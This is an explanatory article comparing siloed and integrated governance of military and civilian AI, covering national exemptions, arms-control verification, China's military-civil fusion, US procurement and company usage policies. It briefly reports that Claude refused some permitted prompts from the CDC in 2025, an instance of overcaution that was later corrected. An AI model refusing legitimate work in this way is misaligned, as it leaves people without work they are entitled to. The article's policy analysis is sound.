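# Siloed and Integrated Governance of Military and Civilian AI

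## What does it mean to govern military and civilian AI separately or together?

Governments have begun to pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI), but most of these laws don't cover military use. South Korea's framework act on AI, for example, took effect on 22 January 2026 and puts heavier duties on "high-impact" systems, meaning those that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, a company offering such a system must carry out a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as the technology allows, protect users, ensure human oversight and keep records of its safety measures. Article 4(2) exempts systems developed and deployed only for national defence or security. A presidential decree designates which systems qualify.

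Face recognition software illustrates the effect. The law's list of high-impact uses, as translated in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, includes the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigations and arrests. A firm that sells face recognition to detectives for that purpose therefore has all the duties above. If it builds a version for the army alone, and the decree covers that version, it has none of them under this act, though the software may match faces in exactly the same way. A product that the firm sells to both customers is not exclusively military, so on a plain reading the law still applies to it. The responsible ministry is generally holding back fines for at least the first year, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic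 Act*. The exemption has critics in South Korea, and the digital-rights network APC (2025) listed it among the law's disputed points.

The South Korean exemption is an example of siloed governance. **Siloed governance** means rules and institutions that keep military and civilian uses of a technology strictly apart, each with its own law and forum. **Integrated governance** means rules or institutions that cover both uses or deliberately connect them. Under an exemption like South Korea's, the army is still subject to other law, which different people write and enforce.

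*Piercing the Veil*, a July 2026 essay by the international lawyer Jimena Viveros Álvarez, draws a similar contrast. The conventional approach maintains "a strict division between military and civil uses of technologies". The other approach tries to coordinate responses across peace and security as a whole, because AI has both kinds of use and crosses borders. She judges that most current efforts are still siloed, but she also advocates the second approach and calls the first untenable. "Siloed" is a critic's word, and governments give their reasons for excluding military AI in different terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), itself uneasy about the gap, traced the exclusion of military AI from the European Union's AI Act to the member states' sovereign right to look after their own security.

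### Dual-use technology

Specialists in arms control and export control call a technology dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military purposes. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) also describes a looser sense, used in debates about technology and society, in which something is dual-use if it has a good or harmless main purpose and a harmful secondary one that its developers never intended. Only the looser sense covers cases with no military involvement, such as the fake recording, made with AI and released days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The choice between siloed and integrated governance concerns technology that is dual-use in the narrower sense.

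Commercial drones fit the narrow sense well. DJI, the largest maker, publicly opposes any combat use of its products, but fighters in Ukraine have flown them on a massive scale. Boulanin and his co-authors, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concede that people can use almost anything for violence, including pick-up trucks and machetes. They think AI differs in degree because it lowers the skill that some sophisticated attacks require, lets attackers work at a much larger scale, and may create new ways to do harm.

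Data, algorithms, technical standards and even ways of classifying people move between settings, just as finished products do. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of robot swarms in disaster response, follows them across humanitarian, police, border and military settings. A flood-mapping system may later support border surveillance, and a category that rescuers devised to find people in need may become an indicator of threat.

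Two more terms are needed to explain why the question has become harder with AI than it was with most machines. A **general-purpose model** is an AI model that developers don't train for any single task and that companies can use to build many different products. The large language models behind today's chatbots are a familiar example. The same model can summarise a patient's file or an intelligence report, even if its developer planned for neither use. Viveros Álvarez notes that US forces reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela.

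The **life cycle** of an AI system runs from design, data and training to use and retirement. The UN Secretary-General's report of June 2025, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, records a call from states for rules that cover the whole life cycle, including sale and procurement. A system can be civilian at one stage and military at the next, as when an army buys a system for the front that engineers designed and tested for warehouses. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research institute, warns about this step in its *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, since the new user may skip the testing that the new setting requires. Rules that apply only during development may come before anyone knows what the system will be used for, and rules that apply only to its final use come after it has been designed and tested.

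### What "separate" can refer to

Military and civilian AI can be separate in at least three respects: the scope of the law, the forum in which states negotiate, and the technology itself. Arguments about separation become confused when one side means the law and the other means the technology.

Separate legal scope means that a law leaves out military use, as South Korea's does. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) urges defence officials, and firms that sell to both military and civilian buyers, to follow civilian rule-making closely and make their views known, because rules that formally exclude them can still shape their work. Suppliers are one likely route for this influence, since a firm that redesigns its product to satisfy a civilian regulator may well sell the redesigned version to the army too.

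Governing military and civilian AI separately can mean discussing them in different forums. In the talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, diplomats largely left aside how civilian advances in AI might be turned into weapons, because military use was outside the scope. Two other sets of talks kept strictly to military uses. One takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. The other is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023 outside the UN. Boulanin and colleagues, who describe this division, find that none of these forums makes the conversion of civilian products into military capabilities its main subject.

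Separate technology would mean that armed forces use different models, data and suppliers from everyone else. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2024) comes close to recommending this, concluding that it may be necessary to insulate military AI, and personal data, from commercial models. It focuses on commercial models used for intelligence, surveillance and target selection. These models draw on personal data, and nobody can reliably prevent that data from being used for military surveillance and targeting, including by an adversary. Bringing a commercial model into a military system also gives attackers more ways in. Universities can adopt a related kind of separation, the civil clause, which commits them to research for civilian purposes only. This is under pressure in Germany. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Jürgen Scheffran, 2025) reports that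 an expert commission on research and innovation advised the country to rethink the strict separation of civilian and military research and to dissolve it where appropriate.

Military and civilian AI can have separate laws, diplomatic forums or technology without being separate in all three. For example, a defence ministry and a hospital might rent the same language model from the same cloud provider, even though the national AI act covers only the hospital's use and diplomats discuss military and civilian uses in separate forums. If the ministry instead trained its own model on its own machines, and parliament passed a single act binding both institutions, they would share a law but not the technology.

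The first arrangement is much closer to present practice. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes armed forces that increasingly rely on publicly available cloud computing, general-purpose models and research staff. Someone could favour the second arrangement, separate technology under integrated governance, because keeping military and commercial models apart might require a rule that covers both armies and companies.

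### Between the two ends

Fully siloed governance would keep the laws, forums and technology for military and civilian AI separate, while fully integrated governance would have one set of rules and one institution for every use. Few proposals are at either extreme. Viveros Álvarez is near the integrated end because she wants binding limits on AI in all domains and a global body to enforce them, but she says her approach would not merge war and peace into a single legal condition or "militarize" civilian development.

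In the middle of the range, separate regimes stay separate but take account of each other. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), written at the UN's institute for disarmament research, proposes a UN platform for military AI alone. The platform would start from principles that states have already agreed for AI in general, such as those in UNESCO's recommendations and the Global Digital Compact, and refine them for military use. Boulanin and colleagues ask international organisations to coordinate so that institutional silos don't restrict the work, without asking them to merge. Project Ploughshares wants export controls and technology impact assessments that take military repurposing into account. All of these are mild forms of integrated governance, because they deliberately connect the two sides but would leave most of the existing division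 in place.

Some proposals combine elements of separate and integrated governance. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* calls for firmer boundaries between civilian and military work inside research institutions. It also calls for boards that would review a project's civil-military implications, much as existing boards review biosafety, and these boards would have to consider both civilian and military work.

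### Where the military domain ends

Both approaches depend on some idea of what counts as military. The **military domain** covers the activities of armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to the use of weapons, but states disagree about where it ends. In some countries soldiers help the police, guard borders and deliver medicines to remote areas, while in others they prepare for combat, mostly abroad, and leave internal security to other bodies. Persi Paoli and colleagues found no universal definition and mapped military operations instead.

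| Kind of operation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Armed conflict | Wars between states; wars involving organised armed groups |
| Other operations that require force | Counter-piracy, counter-terrorism, counter-insurgency |
| Support to national security | Help for law enforcement, border security, protection of critical infrastructure |
| Military assistance | Peace operations, disaster relief, evacuation of civilians, search and rescue |

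The categories overlap, and the same type of operation can move from one to another as violence rises.

The line between military and civilian AI depends on whether a rule classifies a system by its user or its purpose. Persi Paoli and colleagues classify by user, so even recruitment or finance software falls within the military domain when armed forces run it. The South Korean exemption classifies by purpose, and its wording, "defence or security", covers more than the army. The two tests give different answers when a civilian border agency scans faces for a security purpose, such as catching infiltrators, or when soldiers map a flood for a civilian one. Policing is also hard to classify wherever troops support the police or the police fight armed groups.

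Intelligence is probably the hardest case, because military units and civilian agencies often do similar analysis on similar data. An exemption for "military" use would cover only the military units, while one for "national security" may well cover both. Persi Paoli and colleagues don't see the variety of definitions as an obstacle and recommend flexible frameworks that respect it. But the more freely states can define what is exempt, the more of their policing and border control they can exclude from civilian AI law.

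### The two bodies of law

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what the parties may attack. It binds states and organised armed groups, regardless of who started the war. Its central principles are distinction, which forbids attacks directed at civilians and civilian objects; proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage; and precaution, which requires commanders to check their targets and limit harm to civilians. These rules apply whatever the type of weapon or software, so a commander who takes a target from a decision-support system, software that suggests options but leaves the decision to people, must still follow all three principles. Project Ploughshares doubts that this always happens in practice. It cites Lavender and Gospel, two targeting tools that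 Israel reportedly used in Gaza, and warns that a person who formally approves each target may end up doing so without real scrutiny.

International human rights law governs how states treat people in both peace and war. It protects the rights to life, privacy, liberty and a fair trial, and it prohibits discrimination. It is much stricter than humanitarian law on the use of force. Police may generally kill only as a last resort, to protect life from an imminent threat, whereas a soldier in war may attack an enemy fighter who poses no immediate danger. Human rights law also covers many issues that humanitarian law hardly addresses, such as the mass collection of personal data or biased systems for deciding who gets public benefits. States may suspend some of these rights in a grave emergency, but never others, such as the right not to be tortured.

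Humanitarian law and human rights law both apply in war. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life continues in wartime, and that humanitarian law determines what counts as arbitrary in hostilities. Human rights law often adds more in detention or the policing of occupied territory. Viveros Álvarez calls the protections of the two bodies of law "cumulative". The United States and Israel have disputed that human rights treaties apply to their forces abroad. But the UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 of December 2024 that both bodies of law apply at every stage of military AI's life cycle. In the report that followed, the Secretary-General welcomed this as a baseline and added that important questions about how the law applies remain open.

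Human rights law already covers both civilian and military uses of AI, even where AI statutes and diplomatic forums do not. International humanitarian law begins to apply when there is an armed conflict. An army that uses face recognition against insurgents may at first be bound by the rules for policing and, once the fighting grows intense enough, by the rules for war as well, even if it is using the same cameras and software.

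## Can military and civilian AI be told apart?

Any rule that treats military and civilian AI differently requires someone to be able to tell them apart. Military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish for some technologies and nearly impossible for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to explain how this difference affects arms control, including why states have agreed to limit warships and long-range missiles but have never managed to ban anti-satellite weapons.

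### Distinguishability and integration

The two political scientists describe every technology by two variables. One is **distinguishability**, or how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on physical features, on whether military and civilian versions are made differently, on where and how states deploy them, and on how fast someone could convert one into the other. Battleships are highly distinguishable. They have heavy guns and armour that merchant ships lack, shipyards build them differently, and a warship rebuilt to pass as a freighter fights worse.

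**Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. The military and civilian scores can differ. For example, armies use artillery widely, but it has little civilian use beyond avalanche control.

If two rival states agree to limit a military use of a technology but leave civilian uses free, each has to check that the other complies. When the military version looks like the civilian one (low distinguishability), satellite photographs aren't enough, and inspectors have to go inside. But the more widely a state uses the technology (high integration), the more inspectors learn about things outside the deal, such as other weapons that rely on the same parts, forces stationed nearby, or the trade secrets of private firms, and the less access the state will grant. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can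 expose cheating with less access than the most a state will tolerate. When a technology combines low distinguishability with high integration, no level of inspection is both sufficient to expose cheating and acceptable to the states. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range rockets after 1970) | Inspection could expose secrets, but states can mostly watch from outside (warships, aircraft) |
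| **Hard to tell apart** | Needs intrusive inspection, which states can often tolerate (nuclear technology) | Dead zone (cyber weapons, satellites after 1970, drones after 2006) |

The talks on anti-satellite weapons illustrate the problem. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused because they saw the shuttle as civilian, but they struggled to offer the Soviets a way to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the overlap "makes it impossible to verify compliance" with a full ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American forces and civilian space systems. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. But in June 1979 the two governments did sign a treaty limiting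 ballistic missiles, which they could tell apart from civilian rockets.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, making 29 cases, and they count 23 of these as strong support. That is a good record, but they scored both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, and a few of the judgements look generous. For example, they count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, even though the published results mention no attempt to limit them. The study left out technologies that only enhance other weapons, including AI, so its conclusions about AI are a forecast from the theory.

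### An enrichment plant, a combat aircraft and a general-purpose model

A uranium enrichment plant is hard to classify as civilian or military because the same machines can produce fuel for a power station or, if they enrich the uranium further, the core of a bomb. Satellites can find the building but can't show what happens inside. Nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors inside the plant learn about the country's nuclear industry but almost nothing about its tanks or aircraft. States could therefore accept intrusive inspections. When West German officials considered international inspections in 1967, they worried about industrial espionage in nuclear technology and raised no other security risk.

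Combat aircraft present the opposite difficulty. A trained observer can usually tell a fighter from an airliner in a photograph. But aircraft have many military and commercial uses, and a foreign engineer with free access to an air base would learn far more than the number of fighters on it. States can limit that access because nobody needs it to recognise a fighter. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed inspections but restricted when and where they took place.

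A general-purpose model combines the drawbacks of the plant and the aircraft. Under a treaty that forbids armies to choose targets with large language models, an inspector might receive only the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. The inspector would learn very little from them about targeting, because a hospital could be using identical weights to summarise patient files. To find out, the inspector would need the army's prompts, data feeds and logs, which would expose what the army knows about its enemies and how it plans to fight them. If a company supplied the model, its commercial secrets might also be at risk.

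Arms controllers have sometimes solved this kind of problem with a measuring instrument. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and see no equivalent for AI. Research into the inner workings of neural networks hasn't yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

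CSET's *AI Verification* proposes inspections, aimed mainly at machines such as military drones, that would check whether a system contains any AI and whether that AI could control the functions a treaty regulates. Such a narrow check should reveal less than free access would, but Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that better analysis lets an inspector infer more from less information. A series of harmless-looking reports on chip use could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the reports and study them later with stronger AI. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would work across a whole treaty against a determined state. The dead zone may shrink as these methods improve, but AI is still in it.

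This argument applies to agreements between rival states. The problem is milder within one country, because the regulator works for the same state as the army and its staff can hold security clearances. A parliament could require suppliers to declare their military customers without revealing anything to a foreign power. The theory is therefore much better at explaining why treaties on military AI are hard to verify than why national laws exempt the military.

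### When does a system become recognisably military?

"AI" covers a chain of things that different people make at different times, and some of them are much easier to classify than others.

**Chips.** A large cluster of AI chips is hard to hide because it needs a great deal of power, cooling and networking equipment. But as Daley points out, one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An outsider could estimate how much computing it does without knowing what the computing is for. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explore a secure processor that would sit alongside an AI chip and verify claims about its use, but they think it would struggle to tell whether the chip was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone was delivering packages or dropping bombs.

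**Data.** Some training data is plainly military, such as labelled recordings of submarine engines or infrared images of tanks. Most of the data used to train a general-purpose model, such as web pages and books, is not. Satellite photographs of ports could train either a shipping forecast or a naval targeting tool. Someone who could inspect the data could often make a good guess at its purpose, but the datasets that most clearly indicate a military use are probably the ones armed forces would be least willing to show, because they reveal what their sensors can detect.

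The **base model**, the general-purpose model produced by the first, very expensive round of training, is the hardest stage to classify. Specialised civilian models can be almost as hard. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (The Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) describes an experiment in which a model that scientists use to discover drugs suggested 40,000 possible biochemical weapons in six hours. The same model could still be used for medicine afterwards.

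**Fine-tuning.** Developers can train an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. This is usually the first point at which a general-purpose model itself becomes military, as with Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model that Scale AI adapted for military planning. From outside, the resulting file looks much like the original. In a later chapter on AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe suggest that retraining could cut the time needed to convert some civilian systems from months to hours. A user can also skip fine-tuning and paste military documents into the prompt.

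The **interface** is the ordinary software around the model that determines what information comes in and what the user can do with the answer. If it turns drone video into a ranked list of targets, its purpose is obvious to anyone who sees the screen. But a lot of military AI does work like scheduling lorries or drafting reports, and its interface looks the same as that of civilian software.

**Deployment.** A model inside a missile, or on a brigade's command network, is clearly in military use, but a machine's appearance can mislead. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter describes a civilian cargo ship with AI navigation that has been fitted with missile launchers. Crewless warships need no cabins or life support, so they may lack some of the features observers have used to identify warships.

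Outsiders can most easily observe chips and data centres, which reveal the least about a system's purpose, while the more revealing interface and deployment are inside secure networks and weapons. The trade-off between too little and too much information therefore also applies across the life cycle of a single system. Because the most revealing stages come last, a law that has to classify a model before its release can't do so by examining the model, and must rely on something else, such as a contract or the developer's declaration.

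### Object, purpose, user or effect

A rule can be based on what an object is, what it is for, who uses it, or what effect it has, and each kind of rule tends to fail in its own way.

Classic arms control regulates objects. It defines a type of missile, then counts and limits it, so inspectors don't have to guess anyone's intentions. NIPP (2026), a US security institute opposed to arms control for AI, calls this approach a "category error" for AI because AI is a general capability that improves many other things, not a class of weapon. That is too sweeping if it means no object rule could work, since a treaty could name a particular kind of armed drone. But Afina and Persi Paoli (2025) point out in *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* that not all military AI consists of autonomous weapons, and not all autonomous weapons are necessarily military AI. A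 rule on autonomous weapons would therefore miss much of military AI, such as software that recommends targets to an officer, and might cover an old naval mine that has no AI in it.

Rules based on **purpose** classify a system by what it is for. South Korea's exemption and the EU's AI Act both take this approach, and the Act's test is whether the purpose is exclusively military. But a system's purpose can change after it is sold, as happened with the DJI drones that soldiers fly in Ukraine. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* proposes a stricter version based on what the system does in practice. It would give extra scrutiny to any military system in which machine learning is essential, poses risks of its own such as misidentifying targets, and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises. This would cover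 the targeting software that an object rule misses. However, the regulator would need to see how the army uses the system, and states are least willing to give one another that kind of access.

The **user** is often easier to establish. Fujimoto and Benz define military AI as whatever national armed forces develop, operate or use, and in most countries it is publicly known who belongs to the armed forces. However, this definition leaves out everyone else who fights, so a militia's armed quadcopter would not count as military. In an essay for the Indian think tank ORF, Ariel Conn and Ingvild Bode point out that non-state groups have turned off-the-shelf drones into weapons. Their examples of the danger include the 2018 attack on Russian bases in Syria and the 2021 attempt to assassinate Iraq's prime minister.

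A rule about **effects** avoids the classification problem because it forbids a result, such as the destruction of a school, whatever technology caused it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states move in this direction for technologies in the dead zone, managing behaviour instead of capabilities, but they acknowledge that nobody can respond to a violation until the damage is done. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab. Iranian authorities say the strike killed 168 people, including over 110 children. According to a *Military Times* investigation cited by Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), the likely cause was out-of-date data in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-driven intelligence platform, which still listed the school as part of a military compound. If that account is right, checking the data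 before the war might have saved the children. States can use a rule about effects to punish whoever was responsible, but the rule doesn't by itself require such a check. Humanitarian law requires precautions before an attack, though outsiders can rarely see whether anyone took them.

Lawmakers can combine these approaches, as they often do in export licensing, by listing sensitive goods and then considering who will receive them and why. This fills some gaps, but it doesn't help much with a base model that anyone can download, because the developer doesn't know who will use it or why.

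### Systems that are easy to identify

Some military AI is easy to recognise. Software that steers a missile towards a tank has no civilian equivalent, and neither does a program that picks out submarines from the recordings of a classified sonar. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists 26 examples of military systems with AI or uncrewed capabilities. Of these, 19 are physical machines, mostly armed drones, combat vehicles and naval craft, and the other seven are command software, including Defense Llama and Israel's Lavender. The list is only a selection, but it suggests that much of what people worry about is recognisable. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe also allow that military AI may be distinguishable from civilian AI when developers build it for a narrow military task.

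Civilian AI may also be harder to convert to military use than the most alarming examples suggest. The Ploughshares Monitor reports that experts disagree about how readily armed forces can adapt civilian applications, and in 2023 it observed that sophisticated AI weapons were still difficult to build. After an AI system suggests a toxic molecule, someone would still need to do much more work to make it, and existing controls on chemical weapons are a further obstacle.

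This is a strong argument about the scope of national laws. A parliament could exempt missile guidance from its AI act in one sentence, and hardly anyone would dispute which products it meant. The argument is weaker for treaties, partly because how easily a system can be identified depends on who is looking. A navy knows what its sonar software is for, but a foreign inspector will never see it. Recognising a weapon also doesn't reveal how its AI behaves. Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, is clearly a weapon, and it reportedly has some ability to find targets by itself. A photograph can't show whether a person or the software chose the target on a given flight, and some weapons of this type can switch between the two.

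States could also make military AI easier to recognise. In the early 1960s American intelligence struggled to tell Soviet nuclear missiles from Soviet space rockets, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos while the space rockets still stood on open pads, so the superpowers could agree limits on missiles without on-site inspections. Both sides had built the silos to protect their missiles from attack, not to help arms control. Vaynman and Volpe hope for something similar with AI, and suggest that leading states and companies set standards requiring military systems to use distinct hardware or safety protocols. Armies might have their own reasons to agree, since a separate model with separate training data could be harder for an enemy to tamper with. But satellites can't see training data the way they could see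 silos, so separation inside the software would help a country's own regulators long before it helped foreign inspectors.

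## How far have governments and companies already merged the two?

Building military AI separately could make it easier to recognise, but most large armed forces are doing the opposite. Viveros Álvarez argues that the separation between civilian and military AI "no longer exists in practice" because governments and companies have already broken it down. The evidence mostly supports her on research, funding and suppliers. Oversight has changed much less, and as a result much now depends on contract terms that companies write for their own products.

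### China's military-civil fusion

China has the most explicit policy of this kind. **Military-civil fusion** aims to use civilian research, industry and infrastructure to support the armed forces, and to move military technology into the civilian economy. Viveros Álvarez dates it to 2014 at the latest. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and since 2017 he has headed a commission that directs it. Ministries and provinces are supposed to open defence contracts to private firms, share laboratories, write common technical standards and plan civilian infrastructure with military needs in mind. The government's 2017 AI plan applies the same idea to AI research.

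Companies' legal duties come from laws such as the National Intelligence Law of 2017, not from the strategy itself, which isn't a statute. The 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. According to *Key Concerns Regarding Governance in the Era of Militarisation of Tech*, a briefing by the London campaign group Privacy International, the Chinese army can gain access to huge civilian datasets, and firms like Huawei, Tencent and Baidu may have to hand over user data, locations and biometric information on request. The group gives no example of the army using these powers.

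The strategy has been hard to carry out. Private firms needed security licences to bid for defence work, and the state-owned arms groups had little reason to welcome competitors. That seems to be changing. In 2025 researchers at CSET examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military had published over the previous two years. State-owned defence groups and established institutes were still the largest single suppliers, but most organisations that had won more than one contract were private firms with no declared state owner. So fusion is real in procurement, although in these notices it looks more like an ordinary defence market than the conscription of private firms.

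### American policy since 2025

The United States has no equivalent strategy, and Privacy International accepts that American companies may have no legal duty to work with the military. The government has relied more on money and personal ties. In-Q-Tel, an investment fund linked to the CIA, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit both exist to bring commercial technology into government. In June 2025 the army made executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels in a new Executive Innovation Corps.

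The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers civilian and military AI in one document. It combines lighter regulation for private developers with faster adoption by the armed forces. It also recommends agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. This is probably the part closest to Chinese practice, since the military could claim capacity in civilian data centres. That might affect whether an enemy could lawfully attack them.

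The Genesis Mission followed in November 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers with federal scientific data and use them to train AI models for research. The department runs both civilian energy research and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, and national security is one of the order's stated aims. Viveros Álvarez notes that officials compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, and she accuses Washington of pursuing speed "explicitly at the expense of safety, legal, and ethical restraint". That accusation seems too strong for the Genesis order, which is mainly about science and includes security requirements.

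Her description fits the Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 better. Its passage on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". There, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that signs such a clause can't prohibit any lawful military use of those services.

By then the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, was already buying commercial models in quantity. In mid-2025 it signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. In December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform offering its staff commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. OpenAI later added a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work. Its announced uses include policy analysis, contract review, planning and mission support, according to a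 commentary published by TechNode Global, a technology news site.

The same commentary cites a Reuters report on draft procurement guidelines that would require AI firms seeking government business to grant an irrevocable licence for all legal purposes. If the government adopts them, one contractual rule would cover both the tax office and the army. This would be integrated governance of a sort, but it would remove limits rather than add them.

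### European research money and German universities

The European Union has traditionally funded civilian and military research separately. Horizon Europe, its main research programme for 2021 to 2027, pays for work with civilian applications, while the European Defence Fund pays for military projects. In January 2024 the European Commission published a white paper on whether to keep this division, and in July 2025 it proposed letting the next programme, which starts in 2028, support dual-use research. Under this proposal, the Union would fund civilian and military uses together, while its AI Act would still exempt exclusively military systems.

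Germany is debating whether universities should do military research at all. Its constitution protects academic freedom and does not ban such research, although Viveros Álvarez writes that the research ministry proposed in 2024 to revise the "constitutional policy" that bars universities from it. Some 70 universities have, however, adopted civil clauses, which are commitments to purely civilian research, either by choice or because of state law. North Rhine-Westphalia added a civil clause to its higher education law in 2014 and removed it in 2019. In July 2024, Bavaria forbade its universities to adopt such clauses.

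Supporters of the clauses think publicly funded science should serve peaceful purposes. Opponents reply that Germany needs defence research after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and that nobody can apply the clauses consistently to dual-use work. The second objection is hard to answer for AI, because a laboratory could turn down every military grant, publish a better method for recognising vehicles in aerial photographs, and soon see a drone manufacturer use it. The clause would still have kept the university's staff and money out of weapons projects, which may be all some supporters want.

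### Where oversight stops

Privacy International describes several gaps in the oversight of technology that moves between military and civilian use. Data protection law often excludes military operations and national security. Export controls on dual-use goods apply when the goods cross a border, so they don't govern how a company makes them or what the buyer does with them later. With few exceptions, they also exclude cloud services, even though governments increasingly buy the same services for their armies, police and intelligence agencies.

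Technology also moves from war to civilian life. Corsight AI, an Israeli firm, tested its face recognition software in harsh settings such as war zones, where the software learned to identify people wearing masks and goggles. During the pandemic, the firm marketed it for checking whether people wore masks. Another Israeli firm, AnyVision, drew criticism over the use of its software on Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft sold its stake in the company in 2020, although an audit Microsoft had commissioned found that the software was used at border crossings but did not power a mass surveillance programme. AnyVision renamed itself Oosto and kept selling the technology.

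Privacy International says no comprehensive rules govern such transfers, or the sensitive data that companies collect in conflict zones. The gap is somewhat narrower than this suggests, because a firm's face recognition product must meet the civilian law of the country where a shop or airport buys it, wherever the firm developed it. But regulators rarely examine how the firm got its training data or whom it tested the product on.

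Private security companies also do both civilian and military work, from guarding hotels to fighting in wars. Privacy International finds that licensing authorities seldom consider the surveillance tools these companies use. Data protection authorities often lack the mandate or the staff to review the tools themselves.

### How companies changed their limits

For several years, AI developers' own rules on military use were stricter than the law. Three of the largest companies then loosened theirs within about thirteen months.

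| Company | Earlier limit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses | In January 2024 it deleted that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people |
| Meta | Its terms for the Llama models forbade military, warfare and espionage uses | In November 2024 it made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and later for some allies |
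| Google | Its 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms | In February 2025 it removed both pledges |

Google had adopted its principles after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone video. When it dropped the pledges, its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security. OpenAI and Meta gave similar reasons. Privacy International puts more weight on the lucrative contracts that became available. Both explanations could be true, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

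### How a usage policy works

A **usage policy** is a list of things that customers agree not to do with a company's product. It can bind customers whom the law doesn't cover. South Korea's AI act, for example, doesn't apply to purely military systems, but a developer can put the same ban on mass surveillance into its contracts with an army and a supermarket chain. Usage policies are therefore among the few rules now in force that apply to both military and civilian customers.

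The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy.

Claude Gov, which national security customers have used since March 2025, has weaker versions of these protections. Its monitoring software scores the risk of each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The policy for military customers had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

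Anthropic also distinguished between civilian and military customers, and gave the military more freedom. One odd result was that in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, which was using the commercial model. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

A company can change its policy for ordinary customers at any time without legislative approval, as OpenAI, Meta and Google have done. Large customers can negotiate their own version. The terms may also pass through other firms. The Pentagon, for example, obtained Claude through the platforms of partner companies, which agreed to the policy.

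Whether the company can enforce the policy depends largely on where the model runs. A company that hosts the service can cut a customer off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

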